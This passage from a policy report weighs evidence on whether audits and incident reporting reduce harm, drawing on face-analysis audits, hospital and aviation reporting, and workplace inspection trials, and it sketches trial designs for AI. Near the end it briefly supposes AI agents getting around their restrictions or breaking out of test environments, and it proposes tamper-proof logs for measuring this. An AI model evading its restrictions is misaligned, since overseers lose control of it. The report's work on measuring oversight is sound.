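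*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for classifying gender from photos of faces. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but two misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) then repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

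| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6% in the second audit, about the same as the named companies' rates in the first.

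The results for Amazon and Kairos make one rival explanation less likely. If better methods had simply spread through the industry in those months, these two companies should have had lower error rates too. However, they are not a true control group, so their results don't establish what happens to companies that nobody names.

The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so how much their error rates changed is unknown. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% at the time of that audit, it would have improved by about as much as Microsoft's without any publicity. The companies that were named, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, were not chosen at random and may already have been working on the problem. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could also change the result.

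The second audit used the same collection of photographs as the first, so the companies could have adjusted their programs to do well on those photographs. Even a real improvement in labelling faces might not reduce harm, because that depends on what customers use the labels for.

Despite those reservations, publication of the audit is the most likely reason for at least part of the improvement, because the changes were large, came quickly, and were greatest for the group the audit had singled out. No comparable improvement is known to have followed an audit under Local Law 144.

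### Why the two cases turned out differently

| | Local Law 144 | Face-analysis audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose what to audit | The employer, by deciding whether its tool counts | The researchers |
| Who defined the test | The city chose the ratio; employers, vendors and auditors chose the data | The researchers, who also built the data |
| Who published the results | The employer, on its own website | The researchers, with the companies' names |
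| What happened next | Another audit a year later, perhaps with different data | A second audit with the same test |

The face-analysis researchers could choose the products they most suspected, and no company could avoid the test by declaring its program outside the rules. They tested every product the same way, so readers could see that IBM's product did worse than Microsoft's. Published hiring audits can differ in their data, dates and treatment of unknown applicants, so readers learn little from comparing them.

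The companies also had a specific error to fix. When a program labels a woman's face as male, its developer can add more photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data and count the errors again. An impact ratio of 0.75 is harder to act on because it might result from biased software, an employer's choice of cut-off, or real differences in the applicants' experience, and the employer would first have to find out which. The employer usually can't change the software, since the vendor controls it and the law places no requirements on the vendor.

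New York would need help from employers or vendors to run a common test of hiring tools. The researchers could test the face programs from outside because anyone could submit a photograph and see the result. Outsiders normally see a hiring tool only as applicants, and they do not learn their scores.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) could start with the tools that many employers share. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems, running each one alongside its developer and auditor. If DCWP chose five widely used tools a year, put the same 10,000 test applications through each and published the results under the vendors' names, a poor result would be relevant to every employer that uses the tool. Invented applications would not show how each employer sets its cut-off, so the yearly audits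 of real applicants would still be needed. DCWP has already agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools, but the law does not require vendors to take part, and the City Council would probably have to add that requirement.

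## Evidence from other industries on whether harm falls

Nobody seems to have measured whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer, or whether crash reports made automated vehicles safer. Hospitals, airlines and factories have had reporting systems or inspections for decades, so researchers have had longer to look for an effect. They have found better evidence that inspections reduce harm than that incident reporting does, partly because the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of incidents.

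### Why a count of reports cannot measure harm

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting rate. Suppose the triage program makes 100 dangerous ranking errors in a year and hospital staff report 20% of them. The provider then updates the program and trains staff to report more. A year later, staff have grown tired of filling in the reporting form.

| | Errors | Reporting rate | Reports |
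|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Year 3 | 120 | 10% | 12 |

Errors fell by a fifth in the second year, but reports rose by 60%. Across the three years, the years with more reports had fewer errors, so ranking them by reports alone would reverse their true order.

Real reporting rates can be lower still. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting* (2023), by Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, combined 14 studies in which reviewers searched 22,589 hospital records for signs of harm. On average, only 7% of the harmful events the reviewers found were also in the hospital's reporting system. In one study, reviewers found 10 life-threatening or fatal drug events, and staff had reported none of them. Reviewers also missed events that had been reported, including 19 of 21 in another study.

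When so few incidents reach the system, a small change in staff behaviour looks like a large change in safety. If a hospital's reporting rate rose from 7% to 9%, its reports would rise by 29% with no change in harm. Regulators in England have nevertheless used incident reports to assess how safe hospitals are, according to Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

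Researchers can measure harm without relying on anyone's willingness to report it by using death records, insurance claims or a fresh review of patients' files. They also need a comparison group, because managers and inspectors often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to be better whether or not they do anything.

The most reliable way to form a comparison group is to choose it at random. Otherwise, researchers can compare places just above and just below a cut-off for inspection, or compare how harm changed in places that did and did not adopt a system.

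### What reporting has changed in hospitals

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding problems, such as reading patients' records, and gave no firm evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what hospitals and health authorities did with the reports.

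Thirty-three of those 35 studies described some improvement in how staff worked. For example, a Swiss intensive care unit for newborns introduced a standard prescription form, double checks for certain drugs and new labels on syringes. But that study did not measure whether the changes made patients safer, and few of the others measured outcomes either.

Where harm appeared to fall, it was hard to show that incident reporting was the reason. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to identify when violence and self-harm were most common, then changed its staffing and added treatment groups. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. The improvement may well have been real, because violence is hard to overlook, but a drop in reporting could have produced the same result. Trinity, a US hospital group, instead found that its death rate, adjusted for how ill patients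 were, had fallen by 26%. It had adopted other safety measures in the same years, so it could not attribute the fall to its reporting system alone.

Some hospitals learned of a problem from reports but then chose a weak remedy. For example, a Canadian hospital ran training sessions to stop staff from giving patients the wrong type of blood, but the error rate did not change.

Reporting had clearer effects where a national authority could act on pooled reports. Australian doctors prescribed much less of the antibiotic flucloxacillin after reports drew attention to liver damage. An analysis of suspected drug reactions reported to the FDA between 1969 and 2002 found that 75 drug products had left the market over safety concerns. Incidents involving drugs and blood transfusions were also more clearly defined than most hospital incidents, which made the reports easier to combine.

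Stavropoulou and colleagues found little evidence that incident reporting improved outcomes for patients. Most of the studies they reviewed did not measure outcomes, so outcomes may still have changed. Reporting takes enough staff time that hospitals should want to know whether it helps. By one estimate, staff in Britain's National Health Service spent the equivalent of 1,184 full-time jobs on incident forms.

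Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed whether hospitals can get staff to report more incidents. *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* found four studies good enough to include. Reporting rose significantly in two of them but not in the other two, and the reviewers drew no conclusion for practice. Because the review covered only reporting, even a clear increase would not have shown whether the extra reports prevented harm.

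Later research has not filled the gap. *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals. Only 15 of the studies described anything a hospital did to prevent a repeat. Thirteen of those gave 118 examples. The reviewers rated 27% of the examples as strong, such as a barcode check before staff give a drug, and 31% as weak, meaning they relied mostly on people remembering to do something. The review also cites a Finnish study in which only 2.7% of 16,019 reports led to a written recommendation. These numbers suggest that many reports change nothing, although a hospital may act without writing a recommendation, and a researcher may leave the action out of a paper.

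### How the aviation system works

Hospitals took the idea of incident reporting largely from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

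The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by inviting confidential reports of such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the work in 1976. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. Analysts may phone the reporter for more information. They then remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

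Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA does not use the report against them, and if it learns of the violation in another way, it normally waives any fine or suspension. To qualify, the person must have broken the rule unintentionally, sent the report within 10 days, and had no recent record of violations. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

NASA alerts whoever can correct an urgent hazard and publishes extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter for pilots, so people who file reports can see that somebody reads them. Many hospital staff have no such evidence that their reports are read. The 2025 paper *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of punishment and a lack of feedback both discouraged reporting.

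Nobody has isolated the effect of the US aviation incident reporting system on safety, although a blog post from the Society of Hospital Medicine describes it as "central to commercial aviation's remarkable safety record" and few people in aviation would disagree. Over the decades it has operated, airlines have also adopted alarms that warn of high ground, equipment that prevents collisions, better simulators and training in teamwork. The system covered the whole United States from the start, so there is no similar group of airlines without it to use as a comparison. The number of reports does not show whether flying became safer either, because reporting is voluntary.

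The incentives in aviation reporting may also not suit AI companies. An airline pilot who reports a confusing chart may be protecting their own life, and immunity does the public little harm because it covers honest mistakes by individuals. A company that reports a dangerous model may have to delay a profitable product. Immunity might encourage the company to report, but could also protect it from penalties for its managers' deliberate decisions. An AI reporting system could follow the aviation rules more closely by letting individual engineers report in confidence to an independent body.

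### What hospitals left out

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied aviation's way of collecting reports without its way of investigating them. Early advocates of patient safety hoped reporting would work as it did in aviation, where the discovery of a faulty orange wire in one aircraft could lead airlines everywhere to check the same wire. Airlines could respond like that because they had spent decades building teams to investigate accidents. Hospitals had no comparable history, and many built databases instead.

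In aviation, a short report is enough to start an inquiry, and investigators expect its details to be wrong. Hospitals have tended to ask for longer forms and better data, although a first report rarely explains the cause. They have also treated a rising number of reports as a success. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to England's national system, and people seldom learn much from another report of an ordinary fall. Macrae points out that repeated reports of the same event suggest that staff report incidents well but the organisation learns little from them.

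Airlines usually have an independent safety team that reports to the board. National investigators, who work for neither the airline nor the regulator, also examine the most serious cases. Hospital staff often report incidents to their own manager, who may play down bad news or use it to discipline them.

Macrae's account could explain why hospitals change procedures more often than they can show better outcomes, but nobody has tested it by randomly giving some hospitals investigators and others only a database. The same gap exists in AI rules such as California's SB 53, which does not create a team to investigate the incidents that developers report.

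### Random inspections of California workplaces

The best evidence that outside checks reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industries and regions, all with a single site and at least 10 workers.

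The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can make a firm look more dangerous. Levine (2012) told Congress, for example, that after the federal regulator fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled.

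Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. If both figures are right, the average cost per claim fell by about 18%, so the inspections may have prevented severe injuries more often than minor ones. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period studied.

The study found no sign that inspections put firms out of business or led to job losses. Its estimate of the effect on sales is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

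The study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial. Cal/OSHA chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. The Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence "moderate" in a review. It also noted that the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least part of the difference.

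### What later inspection studies found

The same three researchers then studied a national programme in which the federal agency, OSHA, randomly chose workplaces for inspection from those with unusually high injury rates. This time they had the full list of 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarises the result of the analysis they had specified in advance in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Workplaces that OSHA chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections had no effect, so the result just missed the usual 5% standard.

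That result probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and did inspect 24% of the others within the next three years. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This figure is closer to the effect of an actual inspection, but the researchers had more freedom to choose a favourable method than they did for the 3% figure.

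The federal study may also have underestimated the effect if inspections changed how many injuries employers recorded, because it used injury data that OSHA collects from employers. If an inspection cut injuries by 9% but led employers to record 6% more of the remaining injuries, recorded injuries would fall by only 3.5%.

In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2019) used a cut-off rather than random selection to measure the effect of inspections. OSHA targeted workplaces whose earlier injury rate was above a set level, so they compared workplaces just above that level with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. In the working-paper version, they estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 cases of lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers. Strictly, this estimate applies only to workplaces near the cut-off.

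The newest review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces, but their results varied so much that this average means little. The two most recent studies found a smaller reduction, of 11%. The pool includes both the California study and the federal one, so the review does not independently confirm either. Most of the other studies did not assign inspections at random.

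The stronger studies suggest that an inspection prevents between a few percent and a tenth of injuries. Schubert and colleagues also found that only large penalties improved safety. A law like New York City's, under which penalties start at $500, may therefore have little effect.

### How well these results apply to AI

Employers do not choose their inspector, and inspectors can order changes and start a process that ends in a fine. The California results are therefore better evidence about audits by a public authority than about voluntary ones like those under the White House accord. The Gujarat experiment supports the same conclusion, since factories there polluted less once auditors had reason to be honest.

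A guard that an employer fits to a saw after an inspection may protect workers for years, but an update can make an AI test obsolete within weeks. The five-year benefit of inspections in California is therefore more likely to carry over to AI audits if they change how a company works, for example by introducing a rule that every new version must be tested with missing readings before release.

**Many copies of one model.** A workplace inspection mainly helps one site. Schubert and colleagues cite a study in which inspections at one of a company's sites did not necessarily improve safety at its others. If an auditor finds the empty-field error in the triage program, one update can protect patients in all 300 hospitals that use it, though a bad correction would also reach all of them. In this respect AI is more like the drugs that regulators withdrew than like factories, and a single good report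 or audit could prevent more harm than in most other industries.

**Harm that victims do not notice.** A pilot usually knows about a near collision, and a worker knows about a broken finger, but a rejected job applicant or a dead patient's family may never suspect the software. Reporting rates for such harm could be well below the 7% that Hibbert and colleagues found in hospitals, where trained staff were present. Measuring the effect of audits will also require data that nobody now collects, such as an equivalent of workers' compensation claims for people harmed by a bad ranking.

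There are many providers of high-risk systems but only a handful of frontier developers, which makes the effect of auditing those developers much harder to measure, though not the audits less useful. Levine and colleagues had 818 firms to compare, and the federal study had 13,251 workplaces and still produced a borderline result.

### A trial of audits and reporting for high-risk AI

Bommasani and colleagues recommend AI policies that generate evidence for later decisions. An EU authority could do this by choosing at random which self-assessed systems to check. Random selection would be fair, since there are too few auditors to examine every system, and the unchecked systems would serve as a comparison group.

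For triage programs, a trial could work as follows:

- The authority lists every eligible product before the draw, so that researchers don't have to reconstruct the comparison group afterwards.
- It draws lots by product. Half of the products get an independent audit this year, and the rest get one two years later.
- In a separate draw, it decides which products' hospitals must report dangerous near misses.
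- Researchers who do not know the result of either draw use final diagnoses in hospital records to count the urgent patients whom each program put in the bottom half of the queue. They include patients whom a nurse then moved up.
- They publish their method in advance and compare products according to the draw, even if some providers avoid their audit.

The authority has to randomly select products for audit, rather than hospitals. If auditors examined the triage program at 150 of the 300 hospitals that use it and the company then corrected it everywhere, errors would fall equally at audited and unaudited hospitals, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the audits had achieved nothing. Even when products are selected at random, the authority would have to warn every provider if an auditor found a fault that other programs might share. The warning would shrink the measured effect,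 but withholding it would endanger patients.

Researchers could also use hospital records to calculate the reporting rate, by checking how many of the recorded errors had been reported to the authority. They could then tell whether a rise in reports meant more errors or better reporting.

The number of products needed depends on how much audits help. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that programs normally put 1% of urgent patients in the bottom half of the queue, that this rate typically differs between products by half a percentage point, and that each product has records for 10,000 urgent patients.

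| Fall in errors because of audits | Products needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 |
| 30% | 35 |
| 9.4%, like injuries in California | About 420 |

Adding more patients would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between products. Researchers could reduce it by adjusting for each product's error rate before the draw. If the earlier and later rates had a correlation of 0.8, they would need only a little over a third as many products. Frequent product updates would weaken that correlation.

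Fewer than 840 triage programs probably exist, so a trial limited to them could detect only a large effect. To detect a smaller one, the authority could include other high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, each with its own measure of error. It would need about four times as many products to learn whether combining audits and reporting adds an extra benefit of the same size.

If lawmakers rejected a lottery, the authority could audit every product above a cut-off and compare the products on either side of it, as Li and Singleton did. The cut-off should not depend on reported incidents, because a provider could then avoid an audit by reporting less.

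### What could be measured at frontier developers

Choosing by lottery which frontier developers to audit would prove very little. If three out of six companies were audited, there would be 20 possible draws, so the audited companies would be the three safest one time in 20 even if audits did nothing. The most favourable result possible would therefore only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Comparing states with different laws would not work well either, because developers offer much the same models in California, where reporting is compulsory, as in states where it isn't.

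Researchers could instead run a randomized trial within a company. For example, a developer with 200 internal projects that use AI agents could let outside reviewers examine 100 of them, chosen at random. The researchers would then count how often agents in each group got around their restrictions, using logs that neither the agents nor the project teams could alter. The reviewed projects would have to wait a few months before sharing their reviewers' advice with the others, but the developer should not accept that delay for anything urgent.

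Such a trial would measure minor failures, not catastrophes. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025), a study of hospital reporting, states the assumption needed to link the two, which is that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes. This is plausible for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, since the same weakness could let a more capable agent do more damage. It is less plausible when a person uses a model to design a weapon, because the model might be following its instructions perfectly.

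A decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that audits had worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year without audits and 2.5% with them. The chance of a catastrophe-free decade would then be 60% without audits and 78% with them.
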